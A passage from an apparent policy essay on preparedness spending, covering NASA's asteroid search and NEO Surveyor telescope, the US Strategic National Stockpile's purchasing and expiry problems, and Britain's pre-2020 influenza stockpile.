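The team estimated the share of asteroids each telescope would find by simulating years of observations of an artificial population, allowing for weather, moonlight and other interference. The table compares some of the designs and shows how much of the risk from "sub-global" impacts, those too small to have global effects, each would remove after ten years. The last column includes benefits of every kind. The costs of the ground telescopes are approximate, calculated by dividing the team's benefit estimates by its benefit-cost ratios.

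| Search system | Cost (2017 dollars) | Sub-global risk removed after 10 years | Benefit per dollar over the first 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing telescopes only | None added | 61% | Not applicable |
| New 2-metre ground telescope | $80 million | 64% | 17.7 |
| New 4-metre ground telescope | $140 million | 66% | 11.9 |
| New 8-metre ground telescope | $280 million | 68% | 6.4 |
| Half-metre infrared space telescope | $766 million | 87% | 3.3 |
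| One-metre infrared space telescope | $1,226 million | 90% | 2.1 |

The infrared telescopes in the table would sit at a point between the Earth and the Sun, where they could observe almost continuously. Dark asteroids reflect little visible light, but sunlight warms them and they glow in infrared. Infrared also gives a better estimate of size, because in visible light a small pale asteroid can look the same as a large dark one.

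The 2-metre ground telescope offers by far the best return per dollar, but none of the ground telescopes would find 90% of the hazardous objects over 140 metres within 25 years. The half-metre space telescope also has a higher net benefit, about $1.76 billion after five years compared with $1.37 billion for the 2-metre ground telescope. Doubling the width of the space telescope's mirror is harder to justify, because it adds $460 million to the cost and only $6 million to the total benefit over the first five years.

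The 2017 team chose the figure of 90% rather than deriving it from any of this. It set out to remove 90% of the sub-global risk, and found that cataloguing 90% of the hazardous objects over 140 metres would do so. The Dutch, by contrast, compared the cost of each extra centimetre of dike with the damage it would prevent, and stopped where the two were equal. The team's analysis is good evidence that the target was worth meeting, but it doesn't establish that 80% or 95% would have been worse.

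### Why further searching is worth less each year

A new telescope quickly finds the asteroids that are bright enough and close enough to see, but it can find smaller and darker ones only as they come into range. In the simulation, the half-metre infrared telescope had removed 81% of the sub-global risk after five years, 87% after ten and 92% after twenty. The second decade therefore added five percentage points, fewer than the six added in the previous five years.

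Large asteroids are both the most dangerous and the easiest to see, so the risk falls much faster than the number of unknown objects. The team projected that surveys would have found only 43% of the hazardous objects over 140 metres when the expected loss had dropped from about 2,500 casualties a year to 180. Finding 90% would reduce the expected loss to fewer than 80 a year.

About 95% of the 180 still came from impacts with global effects, caused by the few large asteroids that nobody had found. The financial case for a new telescope rests mainly on finding these, even though the law is about 140-metre objects. If all impacts are counted, the half-metre infrared telescope repays its cost in about two years. If only sub-global impacts are counted, its benefit is $220 million after five years, $578 million after ten and $1.42 billion after twenty, so it takes more than ten years to repay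 its $766 million cost. The two-year payback therefore depends on an estimate of how many large asteroids remain to be found, which is a small and uncertain number.

The calculation also assumes that governments would deflect any object found on a collision course, and it leaves out the cost of doing so, which could overstate the net benefit. It could also understate the benefit, because it counts a billion deaths as exactly a billion times as bad as one and gives no extra weight to the collapse of civilisation, the possibility behind Weitzman's dismal theorem.

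Another difficulty is that the United States would pay for the telescope, while the benefits would go to the whole world. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if casualties were spread evenly, about four of the 100 or so that a successful search would remove each year would be American. At the US value of a statistical life, removing those four would be worth about $42 million a year. Counting only American lives and leaving out property, the half-metre telescope would take about 18 years to pay for itself. Congress had already declared the search to be in the country's interest, but a purely self-interested Congress might reasonably have hesitated to fund it.

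### How the search got its money

For five years after the 2005 law, the search received less than $4 million a year. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, notes that NASA spent more on travel for its headquarters staff than on the search. Dreier is head of space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The five-year total was less than $20 million, while the systems that the 2017 team thought could do the job cost between $750 million and $2 billion.

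In *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered three larger yearly budgets. With $10 million, NASA could keep the existing surveys and radars running and pay for some research, but it would never meet the 2005 target. With $50 million, it could also support a suitable ground-based telescope and meet the target by about 2030. With $250 million a year for about ten years, it could carry out a faster or more thorough search, including one from space, and fly a mission to test ways of deflecting an asteroid.

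For the next few years, Congress kept funding between the first two options. The White House asked for $20.8 million for fiscal year 2011, but the programme got $7.8 million. Its funding rose to $20.4 million in 2012 and $40.5 million in 2014, and reached $50 million only in 2016, four years before the 2020 deadline.

The scientific argument for the search had hardly changed since 2005, so Dreier looks to politics to explain the budget increases. Both early increases proposed by the White House coincided with new plans for astronauts. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a return to the Moon and chose a near-Earth asteroid as a destination instead. NASA explained in its budget request that a larger search would find places for people to visit. The request for 2014 doubled the search budget, partly to find a small asteroid that a robot could tow to the Moon's orbit. The towing mission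 never flew, but the larger search budget remained.

Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its request for the second increase when an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded 23 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013. The explosion had the force of 30 atomic bombs. It blew out windows, damaged buildings and injured more than 1,000 people. It may have helped Congress to agree to the request, since the programme received the full amount. But it was an odd argument for the 140-metre target, because NASA could have met that target without ever seeing an 18-metre object.

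The next rise went mostly to DART, which Congress started funding in fiscal 2017, before NASA had formally proposed the mission. Dreier suspects Congress did so because a laboratory in Maryland would manage it and had no other planetary mission waiting. The planetary defense budget reached $157 million in 2019, about 40 times its 2009 level, but $98 million of this was for DART and $59 million was for the search itself.

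In 2023, six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Such broad support rarely decides an election or a budget. The search for asteroids grew when it also served astronauts or a particular laboratory, which is consistent with Healy and Malhotra's finding that politicians gain little from protection that everybody shares.

### The NEO Surveyor telescope

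The telescopes NASA already uses will not meet the target soon. They found nearly 500 objects over 140 metres in 2014 and about 400 in 2024. If there are 25,000 such objects and astronomers know 45% of them, finding 400 more a year would bring the share to 90% in the early 2050s. The date would probably be later, because the remaining objects are harder to see.

NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope much like the half-metre design that the 2017 team examined. NASA requires it to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids wider than 140 metres within five years, and aims for 90% within twelve. It will also be able to detect asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun, where glare hides them from telescopes on the ground.

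The project grew out of a concept study in 2016 and soon ran short of money. NASA didn't provide the sum requested in fiscal 2021. For fiscal 2023 the project needed $174.2 million, but the White House proposed only about $40 million. That August, Congress passed an authorisation that required NASA to make the telescope a priority, and then voted $90 million for it. This was the second time Congress had set a clear goal for the asteroid search without providing enough money to meet it on time.

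NASA had to replan the work, and the expected launch moved from 2026 to 2028. The estimated cost of the whole mission rose from between $896 million and $991 million in May 2021 to about $1.6 billion by November 2022. The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes the increase to the funding constraints. Some of it might have happened anyway, since the first estimate came before the preliminary design was finished. Even so, the $84 million shortfall in fiscal 2023 seems to have added more to the mission's cost than it saved.

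Caps on federal spending in 2024 and 2025 then left the project with almost no reserves for unexpected problems. It postponed work on the spacecraft to protect the riskier work on the instrument. Renegotiating two contracts after the delay added $136 million to their cost.

The telescope costs $1.6 billion, about twice as much as the half-metre design in the 2017 study, before adjusting for inflation. If the benefits were the same, they would still exceed the cost within five years. But if only sub-global impacts were counted, the telescope would not pay for itself even in twenty years, so the higher price makes the case for it depend even more on the large asteroids not yet discovered.

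The schedule has held since then. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*, a news report on a House hearing in May 2025, described the project as several months ahead of its commitment to launch by June 2028, with support from both parties. Engineers attached the telescope to its base frame that September. NASA (2026) announced on 26 October that the sunshade, the largest part of the spacecraft, was ready. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. A twelve-year search starting then would end in late 2039, almost two decades after the deadline in the law.

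### 2024 YR4 and the warning system

The system for acting on a discovery had a real test in early 2025. In late December 2024, a telescope in a NASA-funded warning network had found the asteroid 2024 YR4 just after it passed the Earth. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but below the size threshold in the 2005 law. NASA's monitoring software calculated a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

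NASA's rules require it to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies when an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of impact. When the estimate passed 1% in January, NASA notified them and the United Nations. The estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February and was well below 1% three days later. Further observations then showed that the chance of an impact over the next century was negligible.

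It is normal for an asteroid's estimated impact probability to rise and then suddenly fall. Early observations allow a wide range of future paths, of which the Earth covers a small part. As better measurements narrow the range, the Earth covers a larger share of it, and the probability rises. If the asteroid is going to miss, the range eventually no longer includes the Earth, and the probability drops sharply.

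The episode is encouraging about detection and communication. NASA had no official procedure for such warnings when its inspector general audited the programme in 2014, and the one it has since written worked. But 2024 YR4 was growing fainter as it moved away, and after the first weeks only large telescopes could follow it. If the estimated chance of impact had still been 3% when it faded from view, astronomers would have had to wait until its return in 2028 to learn more. Governments would have had to decide whether to prepare a deflection mission for an asteroid that had about a 97% chance of missing Earth. Nobody had to make that decision, so the hardest part of the system remains untested.

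In May 2025, NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office had one full-time civil servant, a contractor and some part-time staff, who together did the work of about three full-time people. The office oversees the searches, the warnings and much of the international coordination, and NASA's strategy lists 42 actions for planetary defense. The inspector general had also found one official running the programme in 2014, so the number of people managing it had grown little even though its funding had increased.

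An internal NASA review in 2023 described the planetary defense office as understaffed. The branch that wrote it expected resistance from senior managers, so NASA never released it, and in March 2025 the agency announced that it was closing the branch. The office's own review proposed new posts and a more senior director, but NASA had made neither change by January 2025. Both reviews attributed the problem partly to the office's place inside a science division. Planetary defense provides a public service, so it competes poorly for money and posts with missions that answer scientific questions.

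Ground telescopes will remain important after NEO Surveyor starts work. NEO Surveyor and the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should together increase the number of detections about tenfold, and other telescopes will have to follow up many of them. NASA's survey instruments are more than 21 years old on average. One observatory told the inspector general that it needed to replace two old cameras. Another said that much of its small staff might soon retire and that it had no grant money to train successors.

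Radar is even scarcer. A few minutes of radar observation can determine an orbit precisely enough to predict close approaches centuries ahead. The giant radar telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020 after poor maintenance, which left a NASA antenna at Goldstone in California as the main instrument. It can observe only about 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year because spacecraft also need it for communication. NASA planned to take it out of service for two years of maintenance between 2026 and 2028, a period that includes the earliest launch date for NEO Surveyor.

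The NASA Office of Inspector General made six recommendations, including stable funding for the NEO Surveyor telescope and a long-term plan for what comes after it. NASA agreed with them fully or in part. The ground-based search and related research had $41 million for fiscal 2025, but NASA projected at the time that total planetary defense funding would drop sharply after fiscal 2027, once most of the spending on building the telescope was over. From 2028 there would be enough to run the telescope and continue the existing search, but not to start another mission.

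The request for fiscal 2026 also proposed cancelling a visit to Apophis, an asteroid 370 metres wide that will pass within 32,000 kilometres of the Earth in April 2029. An object of that size comes that close about once in 7,500 years. The spacecraft is already in flight after finishing a mission to another asteroid, and its measurements could help engineers judge how a similar object would respond to a push.

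## The US medical stockpile: requirements, purchases and decay

The Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's reserve of medicines and medical supplies, holds about $11.9 billion worth of goods. Much of its yearly budget goes to replacing goods that are about to expire. An anthrax vaccine, for example, expires after four years.

Congress founded the stockpile in 1999 to prepare for chemical and biological attacks, and gave it $51 million. After letters containing anthrax spores were mailed in 2001, its budget rose to $645 million for fiscal 2002. *The Strategic National Stockpile*, a guide for Congress by Kuiken and Gottron (2023), lists the stockpile's later uses, which include responses to hurricanes, an influenza pandemic, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department, has run the stockpile since 2018,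 when it took over from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The stockpile contains antibiotics, vaccines, antidotes, burn dressings, ventilators and masks. Most of it sits in warehouses at secret locations. Nerve-agent antidotes have to reach a victim within minutes, so local hospitals and emergency services keep them at more than 1,340 places around the country. ASPR calls the stockpile a "short-term, stopgap buffer" for when ordinary supplies run out. The law is less specific and leaves the health secretary to decide which emergencies to prepare for and how much to hold.

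### From a threat to a purchase

The Department of Homeland Security first decides whether a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent is a "material threat", meaning one that could affect national security. It has identified 17, including anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin. The health department then works out what an attack would do to the public and which medicines would help. Analysts estimate how many people would need treatment in a given scenario, such as a release of anthrax spores over a city. The requirement is that number multiplied by the doses each person needs.

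Unlike the stock formula, this multiplication leaves out the chance of an attack, although that chance helps determine which threats are on the list. A scenario with 25 million patients produces the same requirement whether planners expect the attack once in 50 years or once in 5,000.

An interagency group, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, advises on what to buy. It includes the CDC, the drug regulator, the intelligence services and the defence department. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), from Congress's audit office, describes how the group guided purchases for fiscal 2015 to 2019. Specialists scored each product on how critical it was in an emergency, how well it worked, how many other threats it could counter, how easily people could use it, and how hard it was to maintain. An antibiotic that treats both anthrax and plague would score better for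 countering other threats than a vaccine that works only against anthrax.

The scores fed into an annual review, which compared the recommended quantity of each product with the quantity in stock. Because federal budgets take so long to prepare, each review guided purchases about three years ahead. The 2016 review used stock levels from March 2016, was ready in May 2017 and made recommendations for fiscal 2019. Stockpile managers turned the recommendations into a spending plan. Senior health officials cut the plan to fit the funding they expected, and the managers cut it again if Congress approved less.

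In most years since 2009, Congress has voted at least as much for the stockpile as the administration requested. The requests are too small to close the gap between the requirement and the stock, because the stockpile competes with everything else in the health department's budget. For fiscal 2022, health officials estimated that maintaining the stock and adding new products would cost $1.8 billion. The administration requested $905 million and Congress voted $845 million, so nearly all of the shortfall came from the low request.

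Some of the money comes through a separate fund, Project BioShield. A treatment for smallpox has hardly any buyers except governments, so a company has little reason to develop one unless it trusts a government to buy it years later. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of BioShield purchases and allowed the fund to buy medicines that regulators had not yet approved. Setting the money aside in advance made the government's promise to buy more believable. Congress then took back or moved more than $1.8 billion of it between 2010 and 2013, and has funded BioShield one year at a time since 2014.

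Once regulators approve a BioShield product, the stockpile's ordinary budget is supposed to take over the cost of replacing it, so each newly approved product adds to the cost of maintaining the stockpile.

### Following the anthrax vaccine

Anthrax spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, so people who have inhaled them need a long course of antibiotics, and a vaccine helps protect them after the course ends. The current requirement for the vaccine is secret, but early purchases give an idea of the scale. In 2004 the government used BioShield to order 75 million doses of a new vaccine from VaxGen for $877.5 million. This was enough to give 25 million people three doses each. VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006 without receiving any vaccine.

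The government kept buying an older vaccine from the Maryland company Emergent BioSolutions. A 2016 contract covered about 29.4 million doses over five years for up to $911 million, or about $31 a dose.

If each dose lasts four years, keeping 75 million in stock means buying 18.75 million a year. At $31 each, that would cost about $580 million, slightly more than the $574 million Congress voted for the whole stockpile in fiscal 2017. The 2016 contract supplied about 5.9 million doses a year, which could sustain a stock of about 24 million, enough for 8 million people. BioShield purchases of a newer vaccine later added to this. To stay within the budget, several annual reviews still proposed holding less anthrax vaccine, and in 2015 officials also proposed holding fewer antibiotics.

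The newer vaccine, Cyfendus, requires only two doses. Covering 25 million people would take 50 million doses, and replacing a quarter of them each year at the old price of about $31 a dose would cost nearly $390 million. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), a five-year estimate of what the country needs, allows $30 million a year. If the price hasn't changed, that would buy about a million doses a year and eventually sustain enough for about two million people.

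That is a rough estimate, because the actual price may differ and the stockpile already has doses from earlier purchases. But ASPR acknowledges that it scaled back its estimates for Cyfendus and three other products because the full requirement exceeded what past appropriations would cover and what factories could make. The five-year budget is supposed to show needs "without regard to competing priorities", but for these products ASPR has already lowered its stated needs to fit the money it expects.

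### What the auditors found in 2022

From fiscal 2015 to 2021, the health department committed about $4.8 billion to buying goods for the stockpile, excluding COVID-19 relief funds. Nearly $3.5 billion of this was for anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million was for masks, gloves and other protective equipment. Storage, transport and staff cost another $1.6 billion. GAO found that the stockpile contained most of the types of product the interagency group had recommended, but usually less of each than the group had recommended.

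There were also no annual reviews in 2017, 2018 or 2019, although the law required them. ASPR began to reorganise the interagency group after 2017 because it thought decisions were taking too long, and nobody had the job of completing the reviews during the reorganisation. Purchases for fiscal 2020 to 2022 therefore relied on the 2016 review and on direct instructions from the head of ASPR.

The missing reviews may have affected fewer purchases than one would expect. Stockpile officials told GAO that replacing expiring goods had used up much of the budget for years, leaving little for anything new. But without the reviews, the experts had no regular occasion to ask whether the list was still right in the three years before the COVID-19 pandemic.

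ASPR produced reviews again for 2020 and 2021, with little outside advice. The 2020 review raised the recommended quantities of three products, and the 2021 review reversed the increases. CDC officials said they could see no clear reason for the changes. Such changes matter to manufacturers as well as planners, because ASPR deliberately keeps its requirements stable so that companies know what the government is likely to want.

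Neither review met most of the requirements Congress had added in 2019. For example, they didn't report how much ASPR had bought or whether factories could supply what it still needed. Both reviews instead recommended closing every gap, on the assumption that money and factory capacity were unlimited. They didn't rank the gaps by risk or estimate the cost of filling them. ASPR officials told GAO that they had never worked out the full cost of meeting every stockpile requirement, though one thought it would take billions of dollars more each year.

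### Masks and ventilators in 2020

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, officials sent out much of the stockpile's protective equipment. Kuiken and Gottron report that for the next decade, the health department repeatedly put other products ahead of replacing it. Part of the reason was that the stockpile's appropriation, adjusted for inflation, fell by about a quarter between fiscal 2010 and 2013, while vaccines kept expiring.

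The table compares the stock in December 2019 with the 90-day supply that officials set as a goal during the COVID-19 pandemic. The last column divides the stock by the daily use that the goal implies.

| Item | In stock, December 2019 | 90-day goal | Days the 2019 stock would have lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4,500 million | 0.3 |
| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8 million | 265 million | 1.6 |
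| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 300 million | 3.8 |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 400 million | 6.9 |
| Eye protection | 5.8 million | 18 million | 29 |

Replacing the masks from 2009 would have helped, but demand would probably still have exceeded supply. The stockpile was not designed to supply the whole country for months.

Some of what remained was in poor condition. Much of the protective equipment was left over from the response to the 2009 pandemic, and in March 2020 a county in Alabama received several thousand masks that had rotted. Ventilators don't expire as masks do, but they need regular servicing. The stockpile had about 19,000, and the New York Times reported in April 2020 that more than 2,000 were unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer. Inventories include ventilators whether or not they work, so a maintenance lapse can go unnoticed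 until someone needs the machines.

The government then bought much more, committing $6.1 billion of relief money in fiscal 2020 and 2021 to COVID-19 supplies for the stockpile. By February 2022 the stockpile held 158,000 ventilators and 626 million N95 respirators. ASPR expected to pay $111 million a year to store, service and repair the ventilators, or about $700 each. The total was 13% of the stockpile's 2022 appropriation.

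Starting in early 2022, the White House gave away 400 million respirators from this extra stock. According to ASPR's budget request, *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), in fiscal 2025 the agency closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment and one for ultra-cold products, which freed about $38 million that year for other uses. Closing them may well have been sensible, but it shows that emergency money can pay for stock without covering the upkeep of the warehouses that hold it.

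### The bill for replacing expired medicines

ASPR has estimated the cost of maintaining the supply of certain products first bought through BioShield. Its 2026 figures follow the president's budget proposal, and its 2027 figures are what ASPR's specialists think is needed.

| Product | Use | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukine | Radiation sickness | 30.0 | 191.5 |
| Jynneos | Smallpox vaccine | 0 | 120.0 |
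| Anthim | Anthrax antitoxin | 30.0 | 112.5 |
| Inmazeb | Ebola treatment | 0 | 100.0 |
| TPOXX capsules | Smallpox treatment | 30.0 | 72.3 |
| HBAT | Botulism antitoxin | 9.8 | 66.8 |
| Ervebo | Ebola vaccine | 0 | 49.7 |
| Neulasta | Radiation sickness | 7.7 | 36.8 |
| Cyfendus | Anthrax vaccine | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Silverlon | Burn dressing | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | | 141.5 | 783.6 |

The 2027 total is more than four-fifths of the money requested for the stockpile's programmes that year, and it excludes antibiotics, influenza drugs and everything else in the warehouses. The five-year total is $2.8 billion, but the text of the same document gives it as $854 million, which is inconsistent with the yearly figures.

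The stockpile's goods are worth $11.9 billion, and its programme budget is about $940 million a year. Even if ASPR spent nothing on storage, replacing them all would take nearly 13 years, but an anthrax vaccine lasts four years and the smallpox pill seven. BioShield pays for some replacements, and the government may not want to replace everything it bought for COVID-19. Still, without longer shelf lives or more money, the stockpile will probably shrink.

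### Making the stock last longer

The cheapest remedy for expiring medicines is to test whether they have actually degraded. Manufacturers set expiry dates based on how long they have tested a product, and many drugs last longer when stored well. The defence department and the drug regulator, the FDA, began a shelf-life extension programme in 1986. Agencies pay the FDA to test samples periodically, and if the drug is still stable, everything from the same lot stored in the same conditions gets a later date. The FDA can also extend dates outside this programme, as it did in 2024 for amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and for Prussian blue, which removes radioactive caesium from the body.

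This lowers the holding cost, but an extension only postpones replacement, and state stockpiles couldn't use the testing programme as of 2023. Extensions can also hurt the manufacturer. Suppose the government keeps 1.4 million courses of a drug that has no other buyers. With a seven-year shelf life, the factory sells 200,000 courses a year. Extending the shelf life to ten years cuts sales by 30%, to 140,000.

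A second remedy is to leave the goods with a supplier, who sells the older stock to ordinary customers and replaces it, so nothing needs to expire. The government pays for storage and management. Delivery takes 24 to 36 hours, according to Kuiken and Gottron.

Rotating reserve stock into the ordinary market works only for products that other buyers purchase in large enough amounts. If a supplier sells a million courses of an antibiotic each year, and each course can spend two years in the reserve before it is too old to sell, the reserve can hold about two million courses. The stockpile needs more of some oral antibiotics than the market could absorb, and there is almost no ordinary market for an anthrax vaccine.

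The health department ended all its contracts of this kind in 2017. Officials told GAO that the contracts weren't cost-effective or did little for preparedness, for example because the distribution sites were too close together. ASPR started using suppliers again during the pandemic, and now sees the method as best for expensive drugs with a short life. Masks are cheap and last for years, so the government can generally store them itself for less. But then it needs a way to get rid of them before they expire, and in 2022 ASPR said it had no legal authority to sell stock to hospitals.

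### Paying for a production line

A factory whose main customer is the government may close if the orders stop. The 2016 review therefore named five products that the government should buy for the stockpile partly to keep their production lines going. Four were for anthrax and smallpox, and the government spent $1.7 billion on those four between fiscal 2015 and 2021, more than a third of its spending on stockpile goods. One company made all four. GAO doesn't name it, but the description fits Emergent.

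With one buyer and one seller, neither side can easily walk away, because the company has few other customers and the government can't threaten to buy elsewhere. It is also hard to tell how much of the price pays for vaccine and how much pays for keeping the factory open. Outsiders therefore have difficulty judging whether the stock is too large or the price too high, since either might make sense as a way to keep the production line open.

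The arrangement for pandemic influenza is sounder, because the factories that would make the pandemic vaccine already make ordinary flu vaccine every year. ASPR pays manufacturers to maintain extra capacity, a secure supply of eggs and stocks of some ingredients. Its target is 660 million doses within six months of receiving a suitable virus, roughly two for every American. The programme, which also develops new vaccines and treatments, costs $308 million a year. ASPR reported that it met the target in 2025. This must be an estimate of capacity, since nobody ordered 660 million doses that year, but it is based on factories and workers that produce a similar vaccine every season.

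Emergent's plant in Baltimore had no such regular work. In 2012 the health department chose it as one of three centres that would make vaccines quickly in an emergency, and contributed about $163 million. In June 2020 the government reserved space there for COVID-19 vaccines under an agreement worth about $628 million. That month, a government expert warned that the plant needed more trained staff and better quality control.

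Early in 2021, workers at the plant contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, which Emergent was making in the same building. Up to 15 million doses went to waste, and production stopped for about three months. The government ended the agreement that November. Investigators for two House committees reported in 2022 that problems at the plant had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

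The government had paid for a building, equipment and a place in the queue, but it didn't have a workforce used to making vaccines in large quantities, so Emergent had to hire and train many people during the emergency. A government can't tell from a contract for reserved capacity whether the capacity works. One bad plant is a good reason to require a reserve factory to produce something regularly and to pay it according to what inspectors find, though it doesn't prove that reserving capacity can't work.

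### Biological weapons or pandemics

The usual defence of the stockpile's priorities is that private buyers will pay for masks but not for smallpox vaccine. Hospitals use masks every day, so factories and distributors exist without government help. The stockpile may be the country's only source of some treatments. If the government stopped buying them, the manufacturer might shut the production line, and restarting it could take longer than an epidemic. Most people alive today have no immunity to smallpox, and an attack would leave no time to develop a treatment. On this view, government money is better spent on smallpox vaccine, which would otherwise not exist, than on adding a little to hospitals' supply of masks.

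Critics reply that the stockpile spent three-quarters of its purchasing money on two diseases and had almost no masks when a pandemic came. Two advisory boards had warned in 2013 that the stockpile was taking on duties without the money to carry them out, and a National Academies workshop in 2016 reconsidered the stockpile's emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

The market argument is right about which products the government can't leave to others, but it doesn't establish how much of each to buy. It is also weaker for masks than it seems. In the first few months of a pandemic, masks can be as hard to obtain as anthrax antitoxin, because every country wants them at once and the normal supply is no longer available at anything like the normal price.

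A large reserve of respirators would also have been affordable. If each cost $0.20 a year to keep, as in the worked example for the stock formula, 300 million would cost $60 million a year. That is about an eighth of the average annual spending on anthrax and smallpox between fiscal 2015 and 2021, which was about $500 million. A full set of gowns and gloves would have cost more. Moving that eighth to respirators looks like a better balance, because pandemics have occurred much more often than large biological attacks, and most of the money would still have gone to products with no other buyer. Britain had planned for a pandemic and held a large stock of protective equipment, but this caused other problems.

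The interagency group now ranks new respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as its highest priorities. So far this has affected research more than what the stockpile holds. The stockpile's role is also narrowing in some ways. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the stockpile now concentrates on specialised products, many of which are hard to get from ordinary suppliers. States, cities and tribes are supposed to store more of the common supplies themselves.

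### Changes since 2025

This division of labour follows an executive order of March 2025, which moved more responsibility for preparedness to the states. ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* describes the help available as advice, planning tools and support with exercises. As of 2023, no law required states to keep a stockpile. A state that did so would face the same yearly holding costs and have fewer ways to extend shelf lives. The administration has also proposed ending $240 million a year in grants that help hospitals and local health systems prepare.

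In 2025 ASPR also gave up two older parts of the stockpile, the kits for turning buildings into temporary hospitals and the "push packages", which were containers of mixed supplies that could reach any part of the country within 12 hours. The push packages made up less than 5% of the stock and couldn't be tailored to a particular emergency, but they were useful when officials didn't yet know what had happened.

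In March 2025 the health department announced that it would move ASPR into the CDC, which had run the stockpile until ASPR took it over in 2018. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget instead re-establishes ASPR as a separate division, according to HFMA's *Highlights of the Administrations FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

The administration has also started a separate reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the chemicals that make medicines work. These generally keep longer than finished pills, but the reserve depends on factories being available in a crisis to turn them into medicine. ASPR had tried to buy 25 such ingredients during the pandemic but dropped the plan by March 2022, after a change of president. It began again under an August 2025 order and stored the first ingredients that December. ASPR's *Strengthening America’s Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) lists painkillers, antibiotics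 and hormones among the medicines covered. The 2027 request includes $327 million for this reserve and related manufacturing, compared with about $2.4 million for the same budget line in 2026.

The administration asked for $750 million for the stockpile in fiscal 2026, a cut of nearly a quarter. Congress approved $1 billion, plus $850 million for BioShield, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The appropriation became law only on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year and after a government shutdown (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1 billion for the stockpile, the same amount Congress had approved for 2026. That request includes about $62 million for staff that now appears elsewhere in the budget. The administration also requested $725 million for BioShield, a cut of 15%.

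ASPR has dealt with the auditors' complaints about its procedures. It adopted new rules for the annual reviews in June 2024, and the reviews now rank threats and products and explain what the budget can buy. GAO has closed all three of its 2022 recommendations as implemented, and has also closed the three in its *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), which dealt with confusion among states and tribes about how to get supplies. At the time of that audit, ASPR had not updated its main guide for states and tribes since 2014.

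None of those six recommendations required the government to fill the gaps in the stock. The law also requires ASPR to update its five-year budget by 15 March each year, but after delivering one version in March 2024, ASPR did not release the next until July 2026. In the 2026 version, ASPR estimates that the stockpile needs about $6.5 billion over fiscal 2027 to 2029. At $1 billion a year, it would get less than half of that. Even the full $6.5 billion would pay only for replacing the current stock and adding new products, not for raising quantities to the requirement.

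## Britain's influenza stockpile: planning for one scenario

The US stockpile ran short of masks in 2020 after years of spending mainly on anthrax and smallpox. Britain, by contrast, had prepared for a pandemic. Influenza had topped its official list of national risks for years, and in January 2020 it had 400 million items of protective equipment and a large stock of antiviral drugs in store. But planners had chosen the quantities for an influenza pandemic. At the rate of use officials estimated in April 2020, the aprons would have lasted a week.

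### Turning a threat into quantities

The British government assesses possible emergencies in the confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The department responsible for a risk (for pandemics, the Department of Health and Social Care) describes a reasonable worst case, leaving out extremes that it thinks are too unlikely to plan for. Officials score the scenario for likelihood and impact to compare it with floods, terrorist attacks and other risks. Likelihood affects how much attention a risk gets. As with the US requirements, it does not affect how much stock the scenario would require.

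Before 2020, the influenza scenario assumed that half the population would fall ill, in one or more waves of about 15 weeks. Up to 4% of those people would need hospital treatment and 2.5% would die. In a population of 65.6 million, that means 32.8 million people ill, 1.3 million in hospital and 820,000 dead. The register had a separate entry for other new infectious diseases, but the 2017 edition expected such a disease to cause at most several thousand cases and 100 deaths.

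The planning scenario assumed that half the population would fall ill, so the target was enough antivirals to give each of them one course of treatment. Britain's first bulk order, in 2005, had covered only a quarter of the population.

Planning for protective equipment required more assumptions. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the public inquiry into the country's preparations and response. Her *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) sets out the rules that the department adopted on expert advice. The stock had to last 15 weeks, the length of one wave. Staff would use it only in hospitals, and only with patients who had symptoms. The department expected care homes, family doctors and pharmacists to buy their own.

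For England, the requirement came to 760 million items. England would have about 1.1 million of the hospital patients, so this works out at roughly 150 aprons, 330 gloves and 24 respirators per patient.

### The Tamiflu purchase

Tamiflu is a pill that stops newly made influenza viruses from leaving infected cells. Britain spent £560 million on its antiviral stockpile from 2006, according to Chemistry World's *UK committee asks government to think again on Tamiflu*, and £424 million of that went on Tamiflu, according to PLOS. Most of the rest went on Relenza, an inhaled drug that would be useful if the virus became resistant to Tamiflu.

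The department later wrote off £74 million of Tamiflu, more than a sixth of what it had spent on the drug. PharmaTimes' *MPs demand trial transparency after Tamiflu stockpile review* attributes the loss to poor record-keeping by the National Health Service (NHS), mainly about storage conditions. Some of the pills may still have been usable, but nobody could prove it without proper records.

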